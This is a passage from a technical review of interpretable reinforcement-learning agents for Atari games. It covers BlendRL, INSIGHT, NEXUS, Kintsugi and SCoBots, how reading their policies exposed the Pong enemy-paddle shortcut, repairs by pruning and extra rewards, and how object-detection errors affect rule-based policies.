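Logic rules are often too coarse for quick reactions, such as dodging. BlendRL therefore trains a neural policy on pixels together with a logic policy on the object list, and mixes their action probabilities:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

A separate blending module uses the current state to compute β, the neural policy's weight, which ranges from 0 to 1. The rules get the remaining weight, 1 − β. Suppose the submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is near. The rules give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "fire" 0.1, while the neural policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If β is 0.7, the probability of firing is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the agent will probably fire, although under the rules alone it would probably surface.

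The value of β shows how much the neural policy contributed to a decision, but not why that policy favored firing. Reading the rules is enough to explain a decision only when β is close to 0. An auditor would want to know how β is distributed over a whole game, especially in the moments that decide the score, because a low average could hide a few critical seconds of purely neural control.

In Emunds and colleagues' tests, BlendRL averaged 2,139 points in Seaquest and NUDGE averaged 47. In Kangaroo, where the rules cover more of what the player has to do, BlendRL scored 1,956 and NUDGE scored 1,522.

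### INSIGHT: a policy written as an equation

INSIGHT imitates a neural policy with an equation that combines sums, products and powers. The equation computes a number for each action from the coordinates of the objects in the last four frames, and INSIGHT takes the action with the highest number.

Kohler and colleagues reproduce one such policy for Pong. It first calculates four intermediate quantities, t₁ to t₄, by adding up many coordinates with different weights and raising the sums to the second or third power. The number for moving up is then

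UP = −1.1 t₁ + 0.15 t₂ − 0.21 t₃ − 0.041 t₄

This line is short, but t₁ alone combines about 20 coordinates. Because of the powers, the effect of moving the ball by one pixel depends on where everything else is. The size of a coefficient can also be misleading. One of the largest in t₁ is for the enemy's horizontal position, which never changes in Pong, so that term only adds a constant to the sum.

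An equation is most informative about which inputs it leaves out. Emunds and colleagues print a different INSIGHT policy for Pong, made up of five formulas, two of which have more than 20 terms. One of the two formulas for moving up does not contain the ball's position, so a reader can be certain that the ball does not affect this part of the decision. That would be much harder to establish for an ordinary neural network.

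Luo and colleagues did not expect people to read these equations unaided, so they gave them to a language model, along with information about the game, and had it describe the policy in ordinary sentences or explain a single decision. Kohler and colleagues object that such explanations probably come from the model's prior knowledge of the game rather than from the polynomials. A model trained on text about Pong can write "the paddle follows the ball" without using the coefficients. Newer models are probably better at algebra, but they also have prior knowledge of Pong. One test would be to change the equation, for example by swapping the ball's coefficients with the enemy's, and see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

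### NEXUS: rules that choose among neural skills

Emunds and colleagues argue that readable policies become unreadable when they have to specify every joystick movement. NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions. A Pong tree that they attribute to SCoBots has about 30 tests, although Pong has only three moving objects. Some of these tests lead to the same action whether they pass or fail. Others subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one. The SCoBots paper does not include this relation, so the tree may come from a different version.

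Their own system, NEXUS, uses rules for larger decisions. The rules choose a skill, such as "fight enemies", and a neural network trained for that skill chooses the joystick action. For Seaquest, the policy is as follows:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

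The program checks these rules at every step, so it can stop a skill at any time. A language model, GPT-4o, used the game's manual and a description of the object list to draft the skills, the rules and a reward function for each skill. People corrected the thresholds, the order of the rules and some of the rewards. During training, every skill learns from all the recorded play, including steps when another skill was in control, so the rescue skill can learn from steps spent fighting.

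NEXUS has three versions. The "symbolic" version follows rules like those above. In the "neural" version, a network chooses the skill. In the "neuro-symbolic" version, rules determine which skills are allowed and a network chooses among them, so a reader can see which skills were allowed but not why the network chose one.

Emunds and colleagues compared these with NUDGE, BlendRL and PQN, a standard learning algorithm that they trained on the same object lists. They then removed all threats from the games without retraining the agents. The table gives averages, which for NEXUS and PQN are over six runs. Level completion can exceed 100%, presumably when an agent continues into the next level.

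| Agent | Seaquest score | Seaquest without threats | Kangaroo level completion | Kangaroo without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 0 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 0 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 9,417 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 2,483 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 113 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

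In the normal version of Seaquest, symbolic NEXUS collected an average of 12.4 divers and PQN 4.8. PQN had mostly learned to shoot, so it scored nothing when no targets were left, while the symbolic rules sent the submarine to rescue divers. The rules protected performance less in Kangaroo, where the symbolic version's level completion fell from 83.8% to 52.0%.

BlendRL did better than every version of NEXUS in both simplified games, although its Seaquest scores varied enormously between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute its better results to the large amount of handwritten knowledge in its rules and valuation functions. NEXUS needs less handwritten knowledge, but people still have to check and correct what the language model writes.

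Emunds and colleagues also tested NEXUS with a simulated faulty extractor, which missed 10% of detections and shifted positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. When the errors appeared only after training, every agent lost much of its score in Seaquest, though the versions with rules still rescued fairly many divers. In Kangaroo, the scores went up. The researchers suspect that errors during training encourage exploration, but this would not explain why agents trained without errors improved.

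Emunds and colleagues count an average of 3 checks per decision for NEXUS's symbolic policy in Seaquest, against 23.56 for NUDGE. The NUDGE figure assumes that a reader goes through its 16 rules in order, stops at the first one that applies and is equally likely to stop at any of them. Since NUDGE weighs its rules against one another, a reader might have to evaluate all 46 conditions. The NEXUS figure leaves out the neural skills. They acknowledge that the rules explain why a skill is active and its reward function shows what it was trained to do, but neither explains how it acts. The "fight" skill could rely on a misleading cue without any sign of it in the four rules.

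Reading VIPER's tree may reveal something unexpected, because the tree imitates what a network learned. A language model and a few people wrote NEXUS's symbolic rules before training, and training did not change them, so reading those rules shows what the designers intended. Everything the NEXUS agent learned is in its skills.

### Kintsugi: repairing a policy between runs

The policy in Kintsugi (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a knowledge base of labelled entries, such as predicates, rules, goals and recovery procedures. A program executes these entries and records which ones led to each action. No neural network chooses actions at the level of the task.

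A language model improves the knowledge base between runs. It reads a record of what went wrong, identifies which kind of entry is at fault and proposes a change. In one example, the agent carries an object to a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The repair is a new rule to open the cabinet first. Kintsugi accepts a change only if the agent does better on the cases the change is meant to fix, or does equally well with fewer wasted steps. The agent must also do no worse on a protected set of other cases. Once in use, the agent runs without the language model.

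On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, three rounds of editing added 13 rules and raised the success rate from 0% to 100% of 134 games. The games repaired in those rounds also total 134, so Cao and colleagues may have developed the rules on the same games they used for the final result. In simulated manipulation with a robot arm, success rates ranged from about 91% to nearly 100%, but the system did not have to learn the object states or motor skills it used. The main experiments do not include Atari, where an agent has to react within a fraction of a second. The approach still depends on an accurate object list, because the rule about the cabinet only works if the cabinet is correctly listed as closed.

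### Measuring whether people can read a policy

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare four policies for Pong: INTERPRETER's program, NUDGE's rules, INSIGHT's equations and a SCoBots policy written as a rule set. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether they could follow how it used each input and whether they could correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings and NUDGE came second.

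These ratings are evidence of first impressions more than understanding. Participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they rated their own ability to follow a policy. A stricter test would have shown them new frames and counted how often they predicted the right action. The researchers were also evaluating their own system, on one very simple game.

User studies are expensive, so in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues used two substitutes to measure simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action to represent the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. A large tree can take up many bytes and still choose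 an action quickly, because a single decision uses only a few of its tests.

To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as plain Python without loops or array operations. Otherwise, a neural network can look simple because one short command performs hundreds of multiplications. They distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Only about 400 of these were for Atari games, and they covered four games.

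No type of policy was best on every task. Trees tended to earn the highest scores on the Atari games. The best balance of score and readability came from a tree in Pong and from a small neural network in a simulated moon landing. When readability was measured by program size, a compact network could count as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. None of the policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where the object list contains 180 numbers. Input length was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, so shortening the object list may help as much as finding a better way to write rules.

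Kohler and colleagues found that their measures agreed with earlier user studies, for example in rating small trees as more readable than large ones. But both measures depend only on a program's form. Swapping the names "Ball" and "Enemy" throughout a tree would leave its speed and length unchanged but make every explanation people took from it wrong.

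## Finding and repairing faults by reading the policy

A readable policy helps an auditor only if reading it reveals something they would otherwise miss. The best evidence that it can comes from Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot that was beating its opponent and found that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. Extraction errors are an unlikely explanation, because the agent's object lists came from the emulator's memory and were nearly perfect.

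### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues print one path through the tree, which contains six tests and ends in the action "up". Four tests compare the vertical distance between ball and player with thresholds of −3, 58, 63 and 72 pixels, and one checks the player's height on the screen. The last checks whether the enemy's paddle is more than 8 pixels above the player's. On a poster about the work, they single out this test and explain that the player moves up because of its distance to the enemy.

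They concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. The printed path alone doesn't show that, since most of its tests are about the ball. If all six tests passed, the ball was more than 72 pixels above the paddle, so "up" was the right move whichever object the agent used. But the path shows that the enemy's position can change the action, which was a good reason to look at how the enemy moves.

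The enemy's program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, with a small delay. To measure how closely the two move together, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%. If one estimates the ball's height from the enemy's with a straight line, the typical error is

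σ · √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the ball's height. If σ is 40 pixels, the error is 40 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 3.6 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that only knew where the enemy was could still hit most balls.

The enemy's paddle is therefore a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer it because the ball flickers. That may be true of pixel agents, but it explains SCoBots less well, because RAM extraction keeps the ball in the object list on frames where the game doesn't draw it.

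Pixel agents had the same fault, and importance maps (also called saliency maps) had made it hard to see. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if an agent were tracking the ball and aiming past the enemy. They may well have been accurate, since these agents did respond to the enemy, but such maps highlight the enemy's paddle whether the agent is aiming away from the enemy or copying its movements.

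### Two changed versions of Pong

To check their interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues tested the agents on NoEnemy, a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The scores of both SCoBots and pixel agents fell to about the level of random play.

This shows that the agents needed to see the enemy, but not why. If the relation extractor sets the distance to a missing object to zero, the test "enemy more than 8 pixels above" always fails, and the agent can no longer choose "up" through that test. The same would happen to an agent that tracked the ball properly and used the enemy's position only for aiming.

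LazyEnemy is a better test. The enemy stays visible, but it stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again when the agent hits the ball back. The enemy's position is therefore misleading just when the agent has to move its own paddle into place.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this version by changing the game's memory. Pong stores the height of the enemy's paddle in two bytes, numbers 21 and 50. Only writing to byte 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites byte 50 at the next step. The program compares the ball's last two positions to tell which way the ball is moving. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program resets the enemy's paddle to the height at which it last touched the ball.

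A pixel agent trained with PPO on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 on LazyEnemy, where random play scores −20.1. A PPO agent trained on LazyEnemy reached 18.1, so that version is not too hard to learn. A small group of people scored about the same on both, with −13.7 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 on LazyEnemy. The agent trained on ordinary Pong still scored well above random play on LazyEnemy, so it had probably learned something about the ball as well.

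A lower score on a changed game does not prove that an agent used a shortcut. The agent may just be bad at adapting to anything new, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They therefore prefer changes that make a game no harder for people. The table gives their LazyEnemy results for six pixel agents trained on ordinary Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21.

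| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the agents went from winning to losing heavily, but IMPALA scored almost as well as before. A motionless enemy was equally new to IMPALA, so novelty alone does not necessarily ruin an agent's play. Nor does training on ordinary Pong always produce the shortcut. It is unclear why IMPALA avoided it. Its training algorithm differs from the others', and according to Blüml and colleagues, its network is more complex.

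### Repair by pruning

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by removing the enemy from the object list and training a new agent. Removing an object is one of four kinds of pruning that SCoBots allow. The table shows how each could apply to Pong.

| What a person removes | Example in Pong |
|---|---|
| Objects or their properties | The score displays, or every object's colour values |
| A relation function | The function that names colours |
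| A relation between particular objects | The vertical distance between player and enemy |
| Actions | Combinations of moving and firing |

Pruning the list Ω_t also shortens the row of relations that μ computes from it. The action selector never receives the removed information, so the repaired agent cannot follow the enemy, whatever the reward. This guarantee is stronger than training could provide.

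The third kind of pruning looks like a more precise fix for Pong, but it might not be enough. If the agent still received each paddle's height as a separate number, a large enough tree could approximate the missing distance with a series of threshold tests on the two heights. Removing the enemy paddle entirely prevents this, but it also stops the agent from using the enemy's position for a good purpose, such as aiming away from it.

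The repaired Pong agent, which no longer had the enemy in its input, scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before the repair. It won points by returning steep shots that the enemy struggled to reach. Delfosse and colleagues report that it could also play NoEnemy, but this is almost guaranteed, because hiding an object that is not in the agent's input does not affect the agent. The score on the ordinary game is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the enemy is.

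Pruning also requires accurate knowledge of the game. In Kohler and colleagues' program for Pong, the actions "LEFT" and "RIGHT" move the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues write that a person could discard both actions because they do nothing, although their own table of settings keeps them. Following the written advice would probably leave the agent unable to move.

A person can also repair a readable policy without retraining it. INTERPRETER turns its trees into Python programs partly for this reason, and Kohler and colleagues report that experts could edit the programs to correct faults in Atari games. In the SCoBot's tree, for example, a person could replace "enemy" with "ball" in the test with the 8-pixel threshold. The agent's play in ordinary Pong should hardly change, because the two heights are so similar, but on LazyEnemy that test would now guide the agent by the ball's height. However,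 a tree may refer to the enemy in dozens of places, and the person has to find and correct them all.

### Repair by changing the reward

Some faults come from the reward instead of the inputs. For these, a person can use the relations in Γ_t to write an extra reward, which the program adds to the game's own:

R = Σ α_g · g

The sum runs over the relations g in Γ_t, and each α_g is a weight that the person chooses. Relations that should not affect the reward get a weight of 0. Suppose the person wants the paddle in Pong to stay level with the ball and gives the absolute vertical distance between them a weight of −0.01. The agent then loses 0.24 at a step where the distance is 24 pixels, and 0.02 where it is 2 pixels.

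Delfosse and colleagues tried a reward of this kind because an untrained agent rarely scores in Pong. They estimate that a random agent has about a 3% chance of hitting a winning shot on each attempt, or about 33 attempts per point. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, that is about 2,000 steps per point, close to the 2,230 they measured. With the extra reward, an agent at the start of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. They also observed that agents trained with it did not depend on the enemy. The reward encourages the agent to follow the ball, but unlike pruning, it cannot rule out the shortcut.

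#### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents learned to stay there and punch. One path in an unguided SCoBot's tree tests the horizontal distance to a monkey and then ends in "fire", the action for punching.

Blüml and colleagues' results suggest that the pixel agents had learned little about climbing. Their six agents scored between 6,244 and 14,269 on the ordinary game, but none scored more than 81 when the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts, leaving the way to the joey safe. In the HackAtari experiments, even a PPO agent trained without monkeys or coconuts scored 0, presumably because it never happened to reach anything that earned points.

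Delfosse and colleagues describe their extra reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the code rewards movement along a particular route. On the bottom floor and every second floor above it, the agent gains 1 point for each pixel the kangaroo moves right and loses 1 for each pixel it moves left. On the other floors, the directions are reversed. Each pixel upwards adds 0.2 points. Walking back loses the points gained by walking forward, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth on one floor.

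With this reward and pruned inputs, the SCoBots completed the level, which neither the unguided SCoBots nor the pixel agents did. But the reward contains much of the solution, because the person who wrote it had already worked out which way to walk on each floor. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues mention a less specific remedy, giving fewer points for punching and more for reaching the joey, which would leave the agent to find the route itself.

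#### Skiing

Skiing has a different problem, which is delayed reward. The agent loses 3 to 7 points at every step for the time that has passed, but the game scores the pairs of flags the skier passed between only at the end. This makes it hard for the agent to connect that final reward with actions it took hundreds of steps earlier. Unguided SCoBots scored −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098.

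The first repair produced a new fault. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distances to the two nearest flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. Stopping there keeps the sum of the two distances at its minimum. If the flags are 32 pixels apart, the distances add up to 32 anywhere between them, but to 10 + 42 = 52 when the skier is 10 pixels outside. Once the skier is between the flags, steering can't reduce the sum any further, and moving on brings up a new pair of flags that may be off to one side, which would increase it.

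They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the score rose to −6,530. They describe this as reaching human scores, but the human score is higher, at −4,336, and the results varied considerably between training runs.

Such a reward is also easy to get wrong. The paper describes a reward for staying close to the ball in Pong and to the flags in Skiing, but the printed formulas add the distances with a plus sign, so anyone who copied them would reward the agent for moving away. The code presumably has the right sign, since the agents improved.

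### What guidance cost in Boxing

In Boxing, where the player tries to punch an opponent, the unguided SCoBots scored 97.1 and the guided ones scored 69.0, probably because the hand-picked inputs left out the boxers' movement. The same omission lowered Grandien and colleagues' Boxing score.

The comparison may exaggerate how much pruning hurts performance. The unguided SCoBots were apparently neural networks and the guided ones were decision trees, so distillation could account for some of the difference. But Grandien and colleagues found a similar gap after distilling both kinds of agent, so pruning probably causes most of the difference.

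Pruning the enemy in Pong and the movement data in Boxing both followed from a person's judgement about what matters in the game. One judgement was right and the other hurt performance, but reading the trees could not have shown in advance which was which. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a user with adequate knowledge and good intentions.

### Which faults needed a readable policy

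Delfosse and colleagues present all three games as examples of what inspectable agents make possible. That description is fair for repairing faults, because pruning and the extra rewards both depend on named objects and relations. The games differ a great deal in how well it fits finding faults.

| Game | Fault | Signs of the fault without reading the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent follows the enemy's paddle | None in the score or in ordinary play |
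| Kangaroo | The agent punches monkeys instead of climbing | Anyone watching can see it, and the agent completes no levels |
| Skiing, before the repair | The agent doesn't learn to pass between the flags | The score is worse than random play |
| Skiing, after the first repair | The agent stops between the flags | Anyone watching can see it |

In Kangaroo, the tree shows that a single punch depends on the distance to a monkey, and punching at that distance is reasonable. The fault is that the game rewards punching so heavily, and the tree contains no information about rewards. A person had to find this fault by comparing the agent's behavior with the game's purpose as described in its documentation.

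Pong is therefore the only case where reading the policy exposed a fault that watching the agent would have missed. Even there, a researcher without a readable policy could have run two experiments, hiding each of the two moving objects besides the player in turn and measuring the score. Reading should save more work in a game like Seaquest, which has far too many objects and behaviours to change one by one, but the trees for such games are also harder to read.

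The reader also has to know the game to recognise a bad reason for an action. The rule "Move up if the enemy is more than 8 pixels above" is a fault in Pong, where the task is to hit a ball, but a nearly identical rule would be sensible in Boxing, where the agent has to reach its opponent to score.

### Why a tree and its network may use different cues

A SCoBot's tree imitates a neural network, but it may not explain how that network chooses its actions. When two cues are as closely related as the heights of the ball and the enemy, the tree can match the network's actions while using a different cue.

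Kohler and colleagues plotted the decisions of a PPO network in Pong and found that many of the boundaries between actions were slanted. Suppose a network uses the ball's height and speed together, and no single test reproduces its choices exactly. In 1,000 recorded frames, "ball above paddle" might match the network's choice between up and down 940 times, and "enemy above paddle" 950 times. An algorithm such as CART, which selects the test that best separates the actions, would tend to pick the enemy test, even though the network never used the enemy's position.

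The opposite error is more dangerous. If the network follows the enemy but "ball above paddle" happens to fit slightly better, the tree will look sound, and a reader would approve a network with the fault.

VIPER does not solve this problem, even though it also trains on states that the tree reaches. In ordinary Pong the enemy follows the ball in those states too, so more play adds almost no frames in which the two cues differ.

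This matters more when someone uses a tree to draw conclusions about a network than when a SCoBot plays with the tree itself, because in the second case the tree is the actual policy. The evidence that pixel agents share the Pong shortcut comes from their scores on NoEnemy and LazyEnemy, not from any tree. A tree distilled from IMPALA's network on ordinary Pong might well test the enemy's position, even though IMPALA's score hardly dropped when the enemy stood still. Comparing the tree's and the network's actions on frames recorded from LazyEnemy would show whether they use the same cue.

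## How detection errors reach the policy

The SCoBot that followed the enemy's paddle in Pong learned a bad rule from nearly perfect object lists. With a trained extractor, even a good rule can produce a bad action, because the object list may be wrong.

In the Pong frame used earlier, the player is at (140, 96), the ball at (96, 120) and the enemy at (16, 118). The small tree moves the paddle towards the ball whenever the vertical distance is more than 8 pixels. Here it is 24, so the right action is "down". The table shows how five kinds of extraction error would affect this decision.

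| Error | Example | Effect on the relations | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The extractor does not find the ball | Every relation with the ball becomes 0 | Stay |
| False object | It reports a second ball at (120, 80) | The vertical distance becomes −16 | Up |
| Wrong class | It exchanges the labels of the two paddles | The vertical distance becomes 2 | Stay |
| Swapped identity | The tracker links the ball to the enemy's old position, (16, 115) | The ball's velocity becomes (80, 5) instead of (4, 4) | Down |
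| Shifted position | The extractor places the ball 20 pixels too high | The vertical distance becomes 4 | Stay |

In the second example, the relation extractor can hold only one ball, and the false ball replaces the real one because it is closer to the player. The swapped identity does no harm here only because this tree ignores velocity. A tree that predicted the height at which the ball would cross the player's column would give about 123 instead of 164.

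One kind of error can also cause another. Suppose two enemies are on the same side of the player, 30 and 33 pixels away, and the extractor's position errors have a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The farther enemy will appear nearer in about 24% of frames, and the two will swap the names "Enemy1" and "Enemy2". If the extractor misses the nearest of three enemies, the other two each move up one place and the zeros go into the last place, so the farthest enemy appears to be the missing one.

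Zeros can also make a wrong decision look right. Suppose a tree for Kangaroo punches whenever the nearest monkey is within 10 pixels horizontally. If the extractor misses the only monkey on the screen, the distance becomes zero, the test passes and the kangaroo punches at nothing. An auditor reading the path through the tree will see "monkey within 10 pixels, so punch", which is a good reason to punch.

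### The SCoBots noise test

To test how well SCoBots handle such errors, Delfosse and colleagues added errors to the object lists from OCAtari. They removed each object with a 5% probability and added random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. They based these settings on the detection results of SPACE with MOC.

If each object is detected in 95% of frames and the misses are independent, the list contains all three of Pong's moving objects in about 86% of frames (0.95³). The distance from player to ball needs only two of them, so it is available in about 90% of frames. In the other 10%, its value is zero and the small tree leaves the paddle where it is.

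Position errors matter much less to this tree. The vertical distance is the difference between two noisy heights, so its error has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. The true distance of 24 is 16 pixels from the threshold, so noise of this size would change the action in only about 1 frame in 12,000.

Velocity is more sensitive to detection errors. A frame-to-frame velocity is also the difference between two noisy positions, so its error is about 4.2 pixels too, but the ball moves only 4 pixels per step along each axis. A test of whether the ball is moving left or right would be wrong in about 17% of frames. Measuring the movement over four steps would reduce the error to about 1.1 pixels per step, but would delay the detection of bounces. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its past movement and combines the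 prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

Agents trained on damaged lists learned policies comparable to those of agents with accurate lists in every game except Kangaroo, where the noise noticeably lowered the score. The reason is unclear. The number of objects doesn't seem to explain it alone, since Seaquest also has many, although with 20 objects only 36% of frames would have a list containing all of them. Climbing may be part of the reason, because the kangaroo has to line up with a ladder and an error of a few pixels could prevent that.

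This is encouraging for object-based agents in general, but it is weaker evidence about the policies people read. The agents in the test chose actions with neural networks, and Delfosse and colleagues did not report the same test for decision trees. A network can respond gradually as a distance approaches a critical value and can learn to give little weight to an unreliable input, whereas a tree changes its action abruptly at each threshold.

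The agents also encountered these errors throughout training, so they could adapt to them. Sudden zeros could badly mislead an agent trained on accurate lists. Keeping a missed object's previous position is less disruptive than replacing it with zeros. In the Pong frame, this would make the vertical distance 20 instead of 24, and the tree would still choose "down". The ball would seem to stop for one step and then move twice as far in the next.

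The noise test was also mild. It included missed objects and shifted positions but no false objects, wrong classes or swapped identities. SPACE with MOC had an average F1 of 85 on the objects that matter for play. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 15% of them, three times the share missed in the noise test.

### Errors that repeat

Random noise is easier to cope with than a real detector's errors. If each miss is independent and has a probability of 5%, the chance of missing the ball on four given steps in a row is 1 in 160,000. A real detector tends to repeat its mistakes because successive frames are almost the same. If it can't separate the ball from a nearby paddle, it will lose the ball on every approach, just when the paddle has to make its last correction.

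A constant shift has a different effect. Suppose the detector always places the ball 6 pixels too low. A tree trained on accurate lists would move the paddle down when the ball was more than 2 pixels below it. A tree trained on the shifted lists could compensate by using thresholds of 14 and −2 instead of 8 and −8. It would play well, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent tries to hit the ball off-centre.

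Detection errors can influence which cue an agent learns to use. In Pong, the enemy's height is enough to estimate the ball's height to within a few pixels, so following the enemy is a sensible strategy for an agent whose extractor often misses the small ball but reliably finds the larger paddle. Agents that read their objects from the emulator's memory do not have this problem, so the shortcut could be more common with learned extractors. Retraining the agent on more accurate object lists might remove the shortcut without pruning.

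### A SCoBot that starts from pixels

Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBots agent with a trained extractor. Their system, DINSA, chooses an action in five steps:

1. SPACE, trained with MOC, finds the objects in a frame and gives each a box and an appearance encoding.
2. A classifier based on k-means clustering names each object.
3. A tracker links each object to the closest one in the previous frame.
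4. The relation extractor computes distances, speeds and the other SCoBots relations.
5. A set of if-then rules chooses the action.

The extractor was trained on 2,048 sequences of four frames, collected while a random agent played each game. A random agent seldom reaches the later stages of a game and may never encounter some objects, which limits what the extractor can learn. The frames were also shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, which leaves Pong's ball less than 2 pixels wide and may partly explain why the extractor often missed it. The tracker can fail when objects cross paths, and an overlap lasting several frames can cause significant problems.

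The rules come from a neural network with one or two hidden layers of 64 units, which learned to play with PPO. An algorithm called ECLAIRE converted the network into rules. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to use the network's hidden layers, whereas VIPER uses only the network's outputs. ECLAIRE works as follows:

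1. It runs many examples through the network and records the activity of every hidden layer, along with the network's final choice.
2. For each hidden layer, it grows a decision tree that predicts the choice from that layer's activity. One path might become the rule "if unit 7 is above 0.4 and unit 12 is below 1.1, move down".
3. It checks in which examples the condition of each rule holds, then grows another tree that predicts this from the network's inputs. The condition might become "if the ball is more than 11 pixels below the player and moving down".
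4. It pools the rewritten rules from all layers and lets them vote.

Earlier methods of this kind rewrote each part of a condition separately and then had to combine all the alternatives, which could take exponential time. ECLAIRE rewrites the whole condition at once. Its running time with the usual tree-growing algorithm grows at most in proportion to d · N³ · m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the largest number of values in any layer.

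Because the rules are pooled from several layers, a single frame can satisfy rules with different conclusions. Grandien and colleagues replaced the vote with a simpler method that uses the conclusion of the satisfied rule with the highest confidence. They extracted the rules from 50,000 recorded game states and made a quarter of the actions random to vary the states.

### What the trained extractor cost

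The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it often labelled trees as the player. These errors distort the distances to the flags. They also affect the order of the objects, which the relation extractor sorts by distance from the player, so "Flag1" may refer to a different flag. Grandien and colleagues expected this to interfere with the policy, but they did not train one for Skiing because its delayed rewards make it too hard to learn without other techniques.

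The next table gives their scores for Pong and Boxing. "True" objects come from OCAtari, and "learned" objects come from the trained extractor. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Game and relations | Hidden layers | Network, true objects | Rules, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, hand-picked | 2 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
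| Pong, hand-picked | 1 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Pong, full set | 2 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, full set | 1 | 17.0 | −15.8 | 5.4 | −3.2 |
| Boxing, hand-picked | 2 | 78.8 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Boxing, hand-picked | 1 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Boxing, full set | 2 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, full set | 1 | 97.0 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 9.2 |

The best rules for Pong scored 14.4 with learned objects and 15.0 with true ones. This gap is too small to mean much, because each score is an average over five episodes from a single training run. The score with learned objects is close to the 16.4 of an agent trained on pixels, so a readable policy can play Pong well from raw frames.

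In Boxing, the best rules scored 51.8 with learned objects and 91.2 with true ones. Most of the loss comes from the extractor, since the network's score had already fallen from 93.0 to 65.0 before the network was converted into rules. Grandien and colleagues call this "error accumulation", a possible drawback of building an agent from separate parts.

Surprisingly, the extractor's F1 was higher in Boxing than in Pong, probably because the measure's error margin grows with object size and is therefore much larger for a boxer than for a ball. Landing a punch probably requires more precision than this margin does. An extractor's F1 is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the policy.

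The Pong rules that used the full set of relations failed badly, but the extractor was not the main cause. With learned objects, the network with two hidden layers scored 16.8 and its rules scored −7.6. With true objects, the network scored 17.4 and its rules scored 4.8, so much of the skill was lost in the conversion to rules even when the object lists were accurate. With one hidden layer, the rules for true objects scored even lower, at −15.8.

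Extraction errors may still make the conversion harder when there are many inputs. With the full set of relations, converting the network into rules lost more points with learned objects than with true ones in three of the four comparisons. This never happened with the hand-picked set. A plausible reason is that a longer list of relations contains more noisy numbers for the rules to test.

These results show that a SCoBot can run from pixels to rules, but not that people can read the rules. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many rules, their conditions were long and complex, and rules with conflicting conclusions could apply to the same frame.

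### Guarantees that assume a bounded error

A more rigorous approach is to prove that a policy still acts well as long as the errors stay within some limit. The robustness check by Bastani and colleagues is a simple example. For each leaf of the tree that gives a different action, a solver finds the smallest input change that would reach it. In the small Pong tree, the nearest different action is "stay", which requires the vertical distance to fall from 24 to 8. This can happen if the extractor places the ball 8 pixels too high and the paddle 8 pixels too low, so the action stays the same if both errors are smaller than 8 pixels.

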